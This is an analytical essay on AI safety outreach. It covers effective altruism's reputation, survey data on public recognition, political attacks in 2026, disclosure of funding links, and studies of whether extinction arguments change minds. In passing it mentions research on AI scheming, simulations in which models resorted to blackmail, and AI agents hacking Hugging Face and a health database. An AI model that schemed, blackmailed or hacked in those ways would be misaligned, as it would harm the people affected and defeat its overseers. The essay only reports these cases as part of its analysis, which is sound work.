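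He admits that keeping such questions out of public attention raises a democratic objection, and that this bothers him. He answers that elected officials should have some time to work on a solution before voters judge the result. That argument depends on officials using the time. Transformer considers it optimistic, if not naive, to expect experts and officials alone to produce strong rules, and suggests that populism may be the only way to get concern about extinction heard at all.

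The general public may also be harder to mobilise than either side assumes. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments in several countries in which political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation shifted people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but made them less willing to take political action and less likely to support extreme petitions. The experiments didn't test warnings of catastrophe, but if those work the same way, a mass campaign would mobilise people less than Leicht fears and its organisers hope.

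### When outreach does harm

Caution about public outreach predates Leicht's essays. *How can I work on public AI safety outreach?*, an online guide, explains that the field long avoided publicity for fear of making a bad impression and attracting the wrong kind of attention. It warns that poor outreach can do more harm than good, and that some people shouldn't do outreach at all.

Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, releases a video only if it will be the best one on its topic, whether in some particular way or for some particular audience. The guide recommends a lower bar for podcasts, which need only be quite good, and a lower one still for talks. The difference makes sense because people searching for a topic can choose among all the videos on it, and may watch a weak one instead of a better one, while forty engineers at a talk would usually hear no talk otherwise.

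If beginners followed the standard literally, few would publish. The guide tells them to start with low-profile projects, ask people they trust for criticism, and take on more prominent work if it goes well. The standard can also be easier to meet in languages other than English. English has plenty of introductions to AI risk, but a competent one in another language could easily be the best available to its audience. The guide names Chinese and Russian as promising languages to start with.

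Even high-quality outreach can carry this danger. According to Transformer, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, one of the companies now racing to build what the book warned about. The book would probably have passed Miles's test. It persuaded its readers that superintelligence was possible and important, and some of them decided to build it. Those readers were also a small and unusually committed audience, so addressing a smaller audience doesn't prevent this kind of harm.

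Most people have already heard something about AI risk, so there is now much less reason to fear making a bad first impression. A new video can still leave them better or worse informed.

### Blind spots

A small community saves time because its members already know whom to trust, but it can also mistake agreement for evidence. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving alone had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Researchers, funders and company staff in the San Francisco area often share offices, friends and partners.

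The article gives two examples of what may follow. Dan Hendrycks called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. A group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with the ape language research of fifty years ago, when scientists hoped to find language and read too much into what the apes did. The critics take scheming seriously, so they want better evidence. Their warning also applies to outreach, because a speaker who quotes an overinterpreted experiment will pass the mistake on to people less able to spot it.

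Hiring can have the same weakness. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* draws on interviews in 2026 with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and 7 people on the hiring side. Five people who knew the hiring process from the inside described questions about applicants' values that actually tested familiarity with the community: which events they had attended, which programmes they had joined, and whether they knew the vocabulary. One applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. People on the employers' side also described the problem, and they have less reason to blame the process than disappointed applicants do.

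A reader with more than 20 years in public health added that people in AI safety had told her that former government employees were too rigid for the field. She answered that public health workers constantly have to make decisions about new problems with too little information. Koehler values effective altruists for nearly the same flexibility, and a field that recruits mainly through one movement could easily overlook it in people outside that movement.

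### The debate that happens anyway

Leicht's advice to keep the subject low-profile assumes that specialists can affect how much public attention it gets. In *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), Jasmine Sun writes that AI is rising in importance faster than any other issue among American voters. She expects that most people who regulate or protest against it will care mainly about how it affects their existing politics. Even 80,000 Hours, which has done much to recruit the committed few, sees an opportunity to reach everyone else. Its *What should you do next?* observes that opinion on AI has not yet split along party lines, and that the opportunity may be brief.

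Some effective altruists conclude that they should join the populist movement. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, a forum post, argues that the movement is happening regardless, so specialists should work with grassroots activists to improve it. Another post, *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, argues that experts who correct the public about data centres do AI safety more harm than good, because they sound as if they are calling people stupid. It says experts should still correct misconceptions, but only after acknowledging that the companies building the data centres don't care about the towns around them.

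Leicht accepts that some issues will become prominent whatever anyone does, and he recommends giving politicians better proposals on those issues before they need them. For example, a campaigner who expects a fight over jobs could explain to populist politicians why raising corporate taxes generally would work better than a special tax on AI use. That takes a few well-prepared conversations. He and his critics therefore agree that specialists should try to shape the public debate, but disagree about whether they should make it bigger.

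### Barnes's proposal to grow apart

In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (September 2023), Tom Barnes suggested a way to keep movement-based and general messaging from interfering with each other. He proposed, as rough speculation, that the two communities grow into new areas instead of into each other. AI safety would expand among people who work on AI and machine learning, while effective altruism would expand in its other causes and as a movement about doing good in general. Effective altruism's relationship to AI safety would come to resemble its relationship to global health, a field in which effective altruists are a small minority.

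Many of the replies described disadvantages of the present arrangement for effective altruism. One participant had met people in global health who were no longer sure that the movement's conferences were for them. Another asked the organisers of a Boston conference whether it was worth attending, and was told that about 10% of attendees would focus on global health. A third worried that people who needed work would switch to AI because the funding was there, not because they were convinced. One person feared that AI safety could suffer too, because effective altruists would concentrate on technical research and private policy work and so hold back activists and AI ethics researchers who might broaden the field.

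A commenter compared effective altruism to a university, where people learn what they could do with their lives and then leave to work elsewhere, and which still matters to the people who come next. Under Barnes's plan, voters worried about AI would never need to join effective altruism, but students unsure what career to pursue still could.

AI safety has since partly separated from effective altruism without a plan. By October 2025 MacAskill saw AI safety groups often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses, and some people in AI safety regarded the movement as a legacy that could fade away. Funding has separated much less, as Coefficient Giving's grants show. MacAskill wants many effective altruists to work on questions that AI safety groups mostly neglect, such as the moral status of AI systems and the danger of people using AI to take power, rather than see the movement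 retreat to its older causes. Hardly any training programmes or organisations exist for that work yet, so people who take it up have to care about the problem before there is a career in it.

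## Does the link with effective altruism cost trust?

Some people want to separate AI safety from effective altruism because they believe the movement's name puts people off. In the 2023 survey of 19 AI safety experts, a majority wanted most organisations with the effective altruism brand to drop it. But very few Americans recognised the name in early 2025, so it could have put off very few of them.

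*Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) reports a survey of about 5,600 American adults from February to April 2025. The researchers estimate that 12% of Americans would claim to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. They therefore asked people who said they understood effective altruism to explain it. About 1% of adults knew what it was on a strict reading of the answers, and 1–2% on a lenient one.

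Surveys without this check produce much higher numbers. YouGov reported in 2023 that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* compares this with an earlier survey of 6,130 people, in which 19% claimed to have heard of the movement but only 2.6% passed the strictest checks.

In the 2025 survey, 65–70% of the people who knew the movement viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively. They made up 1–2% of the 5,600 respondents, or roughly 56 to 112 people. About seven months earlier, *Pulse 2024* had found 51% positive and 38% negative among people who passed the strict test. Jamie E and Moss found no statistically reliable change between the two surveys.

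Even on the least favourable 2025 figures, only 2% of American adults had heard of effective altruism and 28% of those viewed it negatively, which is about one adult in 180. An audience at a public library would probably have included none of these people, but a briefing for journalists or officials might have included several, because awareness was higher among men, high earners, people aged 25 to 45 and graduates, especially those from elite universities.

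People who had heard of FTX rated effective altruism 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. Jamie E points out that this doesn't show how learning about FTX would affect the opinion of someone who likes the movement. Some critics may have first heard of effective altruism through the scandal. The share of Americans who had heard of FTX fell by three percentage points from 2024, to 16% in early 2025.

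Everyone else read a short description of the movement that named AI as one of the long-term risks it works on. Of these, 57% responded positively, 36% neutrally and 7% negatively. Democrats were more favorable (67% positive, 4% negative) than Republicans (50% positive, 10% negative). Approval had fallen slightly since 2024, most among Republicans, and this drop came well before the Trump administration attacked the movement.

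A more recent survey also seems to show that informed opinion is favourable. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Peter Singer (2026), the philosopher whose work helped inspire the movement, cites an October 2026 report in The Economist and writes that most people familiar with the movement's tenets support it. This is weaker evidence if respondents judged their own familiarity, because many of them may only have recognised the words, as in YouGov's survey.

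### What people think of the names

Jamie E and Moss carried out the survey for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that also ran three pilot studies of how people respond to the movement's names and ideas. Donors on Manifund paid for the pilots, with additional funding from Open Philanthropy. Respondents answered on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal".

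The first pilot tested whether causes lose support when they are described more controversially. About 1,400 American adults read a randomly assigned moderate or controversial description of each of eight causes, then rated how much they would like a movement that promotes giving resources to that cause. The moderate description of AI risk was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." The controversial one was about preventing possible threats from advanced AI, "which could threaten the extinction of humanity."

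The controversial descriptions generally did worse. The gap was large for factory farming and digital sentience (the possibility that AI systems could be conscious), but small or absent for climate change and pandemics. Rethink Priorities puts AI risk in neither group. The pandemic result matters for AI because the controversial description of pandemics also mentioned the destruction of humanity, and people liked it just as much. Covid-19 may have made that warning more believable for pandemics than it would be for AI.

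The two AI descriptions differ in more than the word "extinction". Only the moderate one mentions research and regulation, so people may have preferred it because it mentions a remedy.

In the second pilot, about 2,100 American adults saw either names such as "Effective altruism" (690 people), descriptions without the names (696), or both (710). Most names did poorly alone, largely because people stayed neutral about terms they didn't understand. "Effective giving" and "High impact giving" were exceptions, probably because their meaning is clear. Descriptions improved the ratings of nearly everything else.

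Longtermism did badly in all three versions, and people picked it most often as their least favourite item and least often as their favourite. Its description said that influencing a future "hundreds or thousands of years away" is a key moral priority. A speaker who avoids the word "longtermism" but still argues from the distant future therefore keeps the part that people dislike. Effective altruism had a milder problem, in that people liked its description better than its name alone.

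The third pilot compared specific causes with the movement's broader ideas. About 1,200 British adults read the name and description of each item and rated it. In a comment on the results, Rethink Priorities gave these averages:

| Item | Average rating out of 7 | People expected to rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
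| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

People liked AI safety more than effective altruism, but only by about a third of a point. Effective altruism scored about the same as effective giving. Longtermism came last by a wide margin, though its average was still above 4, the middle of the scale, so the typical respondent mildly liked it. AI safety also came close to the top when people chose the subject they most wanted to learn about, and longtermism again came last.

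Rethink Priorities set up prediction markets, where people bet on six of the results, and the favoured answer was wrong in four. Bettors wrongly expected the British public to prefer effective giving to both AI safety and pandemic preparedness, to prefer effective altruism to global catastrophic risk reduction, and to be more interested in learning about pandemics than about AI. They correctly expected existential risk reduction to beat longtermism, and global catastrophic risk reduction to beat "existential security". The odds on the favoured answers ranged from 62% to 72%, so about four would have been right if the odds were accurate. These results give campaigners reason to be wary of their own hunches about which label the public will prefer.

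The samples were large enough to detect only fairly big differences. People also rated several items side by side, which encourages comparison, whereas outside a survey they usually come across one name at a time. Rethink Priorities says measuring how many people each name would attract requires showing each person only one name.

A more serious gap is that none of the three pilots gave people the same warning about AI and told some that it came from an effective altruist and others that it came from, say, a computer scientist. Liking a label is different from trusting a speaker, and this experiment would show whether the link itself makes the warning less believable. With 1,000 people in each group, it could reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points. It would need another group that first read something hostile about the movement, because most people have no opinion of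 effective altruism until someone gives them one.

### The attacks since September 2026

Members of the Trump administration have since given the public such an opinion. In September 2026 several leaders of AI companies called for slower development because of catastrophic risks. President Trump called the fears a hoax, and the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. According to Scribner, Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that organisations linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose demands for regulation could make the United States less competitive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

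A White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families", according to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP story published by eNCA. The New York Post called the movement a "wacky cult".

A speaker who presents AI risk as one of effective altruism's causes may have to defend all the others too. In Rethink Priorities' first pilot, the welfare of invertebrates such as shrimp and bees was among the least popular causes, whereas British respondents in the third pilot ranked AI safety first. An opponent of AI regulation will find it easier to mock shrimp welfare, though it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, than to argue with voters who want AI to be safe.

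Nolan and Forlini interpret the attacks as an attempt to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to laws. The administration fears falling behind China and fears that slower AI development would hurt the stock market. The makeup of the effective altruism movement helps critics portray its members as an out-of-touch elite. In a 2024 survey, about 70% of effective altruists leaned left, 69% were male and 75% were white.

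Nolan and Forlini also report that hostility to AI seems to have grown after the attacks began. This doesn't show that the attacks failed, because news that AI agents had hacked Hugging Face and an Australian government health database came out in the same weeks and could have raised concern by more than the attacks lowered it. The attacks may also have lowered concern among some Republicans without changing the national average.

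Hostility to effective altruism extends well beyond the administration. On the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that a movement that promised to help distant strangers increasingly gives its money to other effective altruists. Its examples include Manifund's hiring of Caroline Ellison, the former chief executive of Alameda Research, who was convicted of fraud. The hire links the movement to FTX again just as the public was forgetting the connection. In December, Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, pointed out that effective altruists did not invent cost-effective philanthropy. She founded a health enterprise and trained as a development economist, so her complaint comes from the field where the movement's reputation should be strongest. A day later, Atwell (2026) attacked the movement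 in *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism*, a column for the conservative site Townhall.

People who run effective altruism organizations have mostly responded by explaining the movement. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that its ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that he saw the attention as an opportunity to be more open. He also said it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, since global health and development has received much more of the movement's money for many years. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that the movement has no leader, but admits that its story sometimes goes untold as a result.

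Singer's response is more combative. He contrasts the lives that effective altruists have saved with the deaths he attributes to the administration's cuts in foreign aid, and he mentions Trump's low approval ratings and the tax cuts for the wealthy. This may persuade readers who already dislike Trump. But a speaker who used it in a talk on AI safety would be asking Republicans to side against their president before they had heard anything about AI.

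Singer also points out that effective altruists were warning a decade ago that AI might not do what people wanted, and that the recent hacks have proved them right. For listeners who accept this record, the link with the movement is a reason to trust the speaker. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher whom AFP interviewed at an effective altruism conference, changed his mind in this way. He had found the movement's interest in AI "a little bit off-putting" but now thinks he was totally wrong. However, people who attend the movement's conferences are more likely than most to view it favorably.

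### Too close to the companies

Sacks accuses effective altruists of trying to hold back the AI industry, but other critics say they are part of it. Connor Williams (2026) writes in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published in AI Frontiers, that the movement is too close to AI companies and "too open to handing the future to AI". He wants humanists to take the lead instead.

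The ties to effective altruism are easy to find. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes Joe Carlsmith's similar move. He had led the Open Philanthropy team that investigated how soon and how dangerously AI might develop, and he left to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, expects the sale of Anthropic's shares to bring the movement billions of dollars. Émile Torres calls the movement a dangerous cult, but the prediction about money doesn't depend on that view.

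A financial interest in an AI company gives people a reason to make weaker demands, which is different from a reason to invent the danger. Someone whose savings or salary depend on Anthropic would lose a great deal from a worldwide halt. They would lose much less from safety tests that large companies can easily afford, and might even gain if smaller competitors couldn't afford them. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) drew on a Politico story about a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers in Washington, and accused the advisers of promoting policies that favoured Silicon Valley. The article is a polemic, but readers can check this kind of suspicion by asking who would lose money under the policy a group recommends. AI companies would lose heavily from the halt that MIRI recommends, so an interest in their profits can't explain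 that recommendation.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru made a more serious charge in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (December 2022), arguing that the ideology of effective altruism was driving AI research and creating a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and the number of effective altruists at the leading companies give the charge some support, but they don't show that the race would have been slower without the movement, because the companies also had commercial reasons to compete.

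Williams's other complaint, about handing the future to AI, concerns the movement's values. Some people think it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI systems to replace humanity. Extreme impartiality could lead someone to this view. If AI systems can be happy, and their happiness counts as much as ours, a universe full of happy machines might seem better than one with a few billion people. Dan Hendrycks warns in the same publication that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for such a future.

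Most listeners would be horrified by the view that AI systems should replace us, so a speaker with ties to effective altruism should expect questions about it. But someone can care about the welfare of AI systems without wanting them to replace us. MacAskill encourages work on the moral status of AI systems in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, and he also wants their arrival to go well for people.

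Defenders of the movement can answer that its closeness to the companies gives it influence over them. A month before Williams's article, Singer credited effective altruists with inspiring leaders at AI labs to call for "pacing of the frontier", or slower development of the most advanced AI. Carlsmith's job gives him some say in how one of the leading models behaves. Critics outside the companies have no comparable influence. But a company gives up little by calling for a slowdown until it actually slows down, and an employee who thinks the company should stop altogether is in a difficult position.

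Effective altruists disagree about how close the movement should be to the AI industry. Some have argued that it should stop being friendly to the industry and attach a moral stigma to AI research and the companies that do it. The criticism that effective altruism is too close to Anthropic may therefore be true of its funders and many of its best-known members, but false of the person giving a particular talk.

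The association can also drive away potential allies who share AI safety's concerns. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates the effects of automated systems, says it takes long-term risks from AI seriously. Yet its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), rejects "Longtermist Abstractions" as a basis for policy. A group like this might support an argument for independent checks on AI companies if the argument didn't include a theory about the far future.

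A group can answer Williams's objection only by changing its funding sources, disclosing them, or recommending policies that its supposed patrons would hate.

### Leaving it out, denying it or saying it

A speaker with links to effective altruism can leave them out, deny them or mention them briefly.

It is often reasonable for speakers to leave out their links to effective altruism. Most talks don't include the speaker's intellectual history, and someone who first read about AI risk on an effective altruism forum has no duty to say so at a parents' evening. Even effective altruists who regret the field's retreat from the movement accept that its name has negative associations and that people working on AI safety needn't lead with it. But Rethink Priorities says the results of message testing shouldn't encourage people to disguise their beliefs.

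Leaving out a link to effective altruism becomes a problem when knowing about it would change how the audience judges the message. Funding is the clearest case, since a legislator who hears from a think tank will want to know who pays for it. Recruitment is another case. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* criticizes effective altruism for attracting people through concern about global poverty and then leading them to fears about AI. A talk that attracts people through AI safety in order to recruit them to an effective altruism group, without telling them so, would deserve the same criticism.

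A story from September 2026 shows how discovering a link with effective altruism late can hurt trust. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with humanity's survival. Ben Goertzel, who also works on AI, reports in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that more than a hundred million people read the post within a day. In the version that spread, a programmer had taken a fresh look at his work and become alarmed. Goertzel alleges that Coxon had worried about AI catastrophe for years, that he belonged to an effective altruist network before he joined either OpenAI or Anthropic, and that the network helped him with publicity. This is one critic's account, and Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems sincere.

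Even if Goertzel is right about Coxon's background, the warning could still be correct. But readers who believed that an insider had changed his mind would treat the resignation as new evidence, because they would assume that something at work had changed it. If Coxon was worried all along, the resignation mainly shows how strongly he held that view. A sentence about his earlier views would have prevented the misunderstanding, whoever was responsible for it. It would also have left Goertzel less to reveal and given less support to the accusation Leicht feared, that the movement was manufactured.

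Denying the link is riskier than omitting it. Dario Amodei has never identified as an effective altruist, but AFP describes him as a key figure in the movement's early days who now distances himself from it. Both can be true, because a person can share a movement's friends, funders and worries without joining it. Saying "we have nothing to do with them" denies those ties too. If a journalist then finds a grant or an old conference talk, the story will be about whether the speaker lied, and the audience will hear very little about AI.

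Some people go further and disparage the movement to show that they are independent of it. Other effective altruists think this damages AI safety too, because informed people can trace many of the field's concerns back to effective altruism. An AI safety organisation that ridicules the movement encourages them to find its own ideas ridiculous. This argument is persuasive for organisations that grew out of the movement, but it applies much less to Geoffrey Hinton, whose authority comes from elsewhere. Speakers can still call FTX a fraud, or say that longtermism is a bad basis for policy, without ridiculing the people who worried about AI early.

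The same effective altruists worry that an organisation that plays down the risk of extinction to gain influence may hire people who never cared about that risk, and eventually forget why it wanted the influence. This is less likely if the organisation tells new staff plainly what it fears and where its ideas came from, even if its leaflets never mention effective altruism.

A brief statement of the link seems to cost little with most audiences. When the 2025 survey described the movement neutrally to people who hadn't heard of it, about eight responded positively for every one who responded negatively. Among Republicans the ratio was five to one. Those figures are about the movement's ideas and don't measure trust in a speaker who admits to a connection. They also come from before the attacks, so the cost among Republicans is probably higher now. An invented example for a group's website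 or the start of testimony could read:

> About half of our funding comes from Coefficient Giving, a foundation with roots in effective altruism. You don't have to agree with that philosophy to judge the evidence here. We take no money from AI companies, and none of our staff own shares in them.

Two of the statement's three sentences are about money, because that is what someone with Williams's objection would want to know about. A group whose staff do own shares should say so instead. The statement doesn't explain longtermism or defend Bankman-Fried, because either would turn the page into a discussion of effective altruism.

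How prominently a group should state its link with effective altruism depends on what it is asking for. A poster for a public talk has no room for the statement, and nobody has to make a decision based on a poster. A group asking an official to support a bill should raise the link before the official's staff find it. With journalists, the safest approach is to mention it in the first conversation, because they may otherwise learn of it from an opponent after the interview.

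Some speakers have no link to effective altruism, but Sacks's phrase is broad enough that listeners may suspect them of one anyway. A nurse or retired engineer who has never belonged to the movement can say so, and explain what made them worry about AI.

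## How far do arguments about AI extinction change minds?

An audience can trust a speaker and still not be convinced. Since 2023, researchers have given people headlines, articles, videos and a live talk about extinction from AI, then asked what they believed. Concern usually rose, at least in the minutes afterward. The size of the rise, and how much of it reflected a real change in belief, depend heavily on each study's design.

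In the best studies, researchers randomly choose who gets a message. The groups are then alike on average in every other way, so any clear difference in their answers is due to the message. A pre/post study is cheaper because the same people answer the same questions before and after the message. But anything else that changes their second answers, such as a wish to please the researcher, looks like persuasion.

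### Experiments with random assignment

The strongest studies are three experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi registered their predictions in advance, which stopped them from picking the best-looking results.

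In the February experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In June, with 4,800 new participants, the rise was 0.25, equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point and the rest not changing. On a ten-point version of the scale, the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of predictions they were testing.

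Five headlines contain much less argument than an article, so a good article might be more persuasive. The capability question also combined two different judgments by asking how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. A person can think that AI could wipe out humanity and still feel sure that someone will prevent it.

In 2023, a master's student at Oxford tested whole articles on 1,200 Americans. Three groups each read one article, and a control group read none. All three articles said that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors used them or because they escaped control. One article focused on the dangers, one on promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

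The frightening article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most and the hopeful one the least. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of those who read the frightening article chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group. Readers of the frightening article were also a third as likely as the control group to choose 1.

The order changed when the student asked about policy. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences could easily be due to chance. These readers also found their article more credible and had more faith that regulation would work. The frightening article won the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

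Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were also more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk within six months. These effects were small, and people can easily say they will do something without doing it.

The main weakness is that the study used only one article for each tone. The frightening article may also have been clearer or better organised. The student also measured many outcomes without firm predictions, which makes a chance finding more likely, and urged readers to be cautious for that reason.

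In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' opinions. They gave 718 Americans with no background in computing seven or eight pages about chatbots' underlying models or about recommendation systems. In one passage, for example, some participants read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Opinions were almost the same in both groups. With both subjects combined, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the last. A speaker who says that an AI "decided" something therefore probably does little immediate harm, although years of such language might have an effect that one session can't detect.

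Another 97 people read what Hou and colleagues called the Doomsday packet. It contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's research on AI models that resorted to blackmail in simulations. Hou and colleagues included it to check whether a single reading session could change opinions at all. These readers came to see AI's effect on society less favourably and lost some confidence in safety testing.

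Hou and colleagues analysed this group separately, comparing its answers before and after, so this part of the randomised experiment amounts to a pre/post study. Their published averages allow a rough comparison with the other participants.

| Question, on a five-point scale | Average change, Doomsday readers | Average change, other readers |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.10 |
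| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.18 |
| Humans could lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.55 |

The last row shows why a comparison group is useful. The second survey used different, more extreme statements about losing control. Before reading, people considered whether AI can influence opinions, and afterwards they considered whether humans might be unable to turn it off. Every group agreed less with the later statements, and the Doomsday readers' agreement fell the least. Without a comparison, their slight drop could look like reduced worry about losing control. Hou and colleagues call the Doomsday readers' result inconclusive.

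This is only weak evidence of an effect. Hou and colleagues didn't test the difference, and it shrinks by about half if the comparison includes only people who read about language models. They also didn't ask whether people supported regulation or wanted to learn more, so the Oxford experiment is still the better guide to those outcomes, despite its faults.

### How to read the Harvard result

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, then discussed the book for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised common objections. Another 13 minutes of audience questions followed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's answers before and after the event.

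In the main question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% and the median from 50% to 70%.

Of the 89 people who answered twice, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 became more worried and 6 became less worried. The median still rose 20 points because a few people crossed the boundary between two answers.

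People answered in ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the midpoint of its range. A change from 59% to 61% therefore counts as a rise of 20 points, and one from 41% to 59% counts as no change. These errors may roughly cancel out, but they make the average less precise than "56.9%" suggests.

The result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 35 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go up or down, at least 29 of them would have gone up in only about one in 17,000 such events. So something about the evening raised their answers, but we can't tell from the statistics whether it was the arguments.

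The change in answers may be a demand effect, in which people shift toward the answer they sense the researcher wants. The audience answered the same questions again after spending an hour with an author who had come to persuade them. Anonymous voting by phone reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it, since people can also want to feel that they have listened well. Giving the same two surveys to a group before and after a talk on another subject would have shown how much answers drift on their own. Testing a group that heard an equally earnest talk arguing that the danger was small would have helped distinguish persuasion from politeness.

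A separate problem is that the audience was self-selected, which limits who the result applies to. These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "Everyone Dies" in the title, and 93% of them agreed with the CAIS statement on extinction risk before Soares's talk. By comparison, 70% of American voters agreed with it in 2023, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. After the talk, 96% of the audience agreed, and the share agreeing strongly rose from 73% to 85%. A hostile audience might have moved less, or it might have moved more because fewer people would have agreed at the start.

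About 180 people attended, and 40 of them answered the first survey but not the second. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise would drop from 6.4 points to about 4.4. It would drop further if they left early because they were annoyed.

The most useful finding for outreach concerns what people already knew.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Average change |
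|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

The remaining attendee had heard nothing about the subject and moved up. It makes sense that newcomers moved most, since the arguments were new to them, but the groups were small. The 60% figure for people who knew a little is nine people out of fifteen, and the apparent reversal among experts is two people. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the talk. Someone whom Soares had just surprised might decide in hindsight that they hadn't known much, which would produce some of this pattern by itself.

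Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Across the whole audience, people whose estimates rose also tended to gain confidence, and Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that they had really updated their beliefs. It could equally mean that an hour with one fluent advocate made a hard question seem easier to them than it is.

Soares was the speaker and a co-author of both the book and the study, and Kestin ran the conversation. These roles matter even if both were honest, because they chose the questions, added the clause about unimpeded companies, and interpreted the results. To their credit, they reported the downward movement among experts and listed most of these limitations. Nobody asked the audience again a month later, so the study can't show whether the change lasted.

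### Other tests without a proper control group

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, used the same approach earlier on a less eager audience. Georgiadis (2023), in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, surveyed 500 people in the two countries, in ten groups of 50. Participants read or watched mainstream media items, such as a 500-word Vox article making the case or a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did.

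Georgiadis also asked people to list the events most likely to cause extinction. After the article or video, 40% ranked AI higher than before or mentioned it for the first time. This figure counts only rises and groups falls with no change, so random changes in people's answers would also put it well above zero. People who have just seen material about AI and extinction will also think of AI when the next question asks about extinction. Support for government regulation was widespread among people whose awareness had risen, but there was no control group, so this can't show that the material caused their support.

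Answers that shift in both directions are a problem, as AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* shows. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran four informal polls of about 570 Americans in 2024. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by only 1.3 percentage points.

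One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. Its heading, like the others', presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling. A reader of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* pointed out that people could reasonably find it compelling as an argument about music. Still, it ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates of the danger, ahead of two real arguments.

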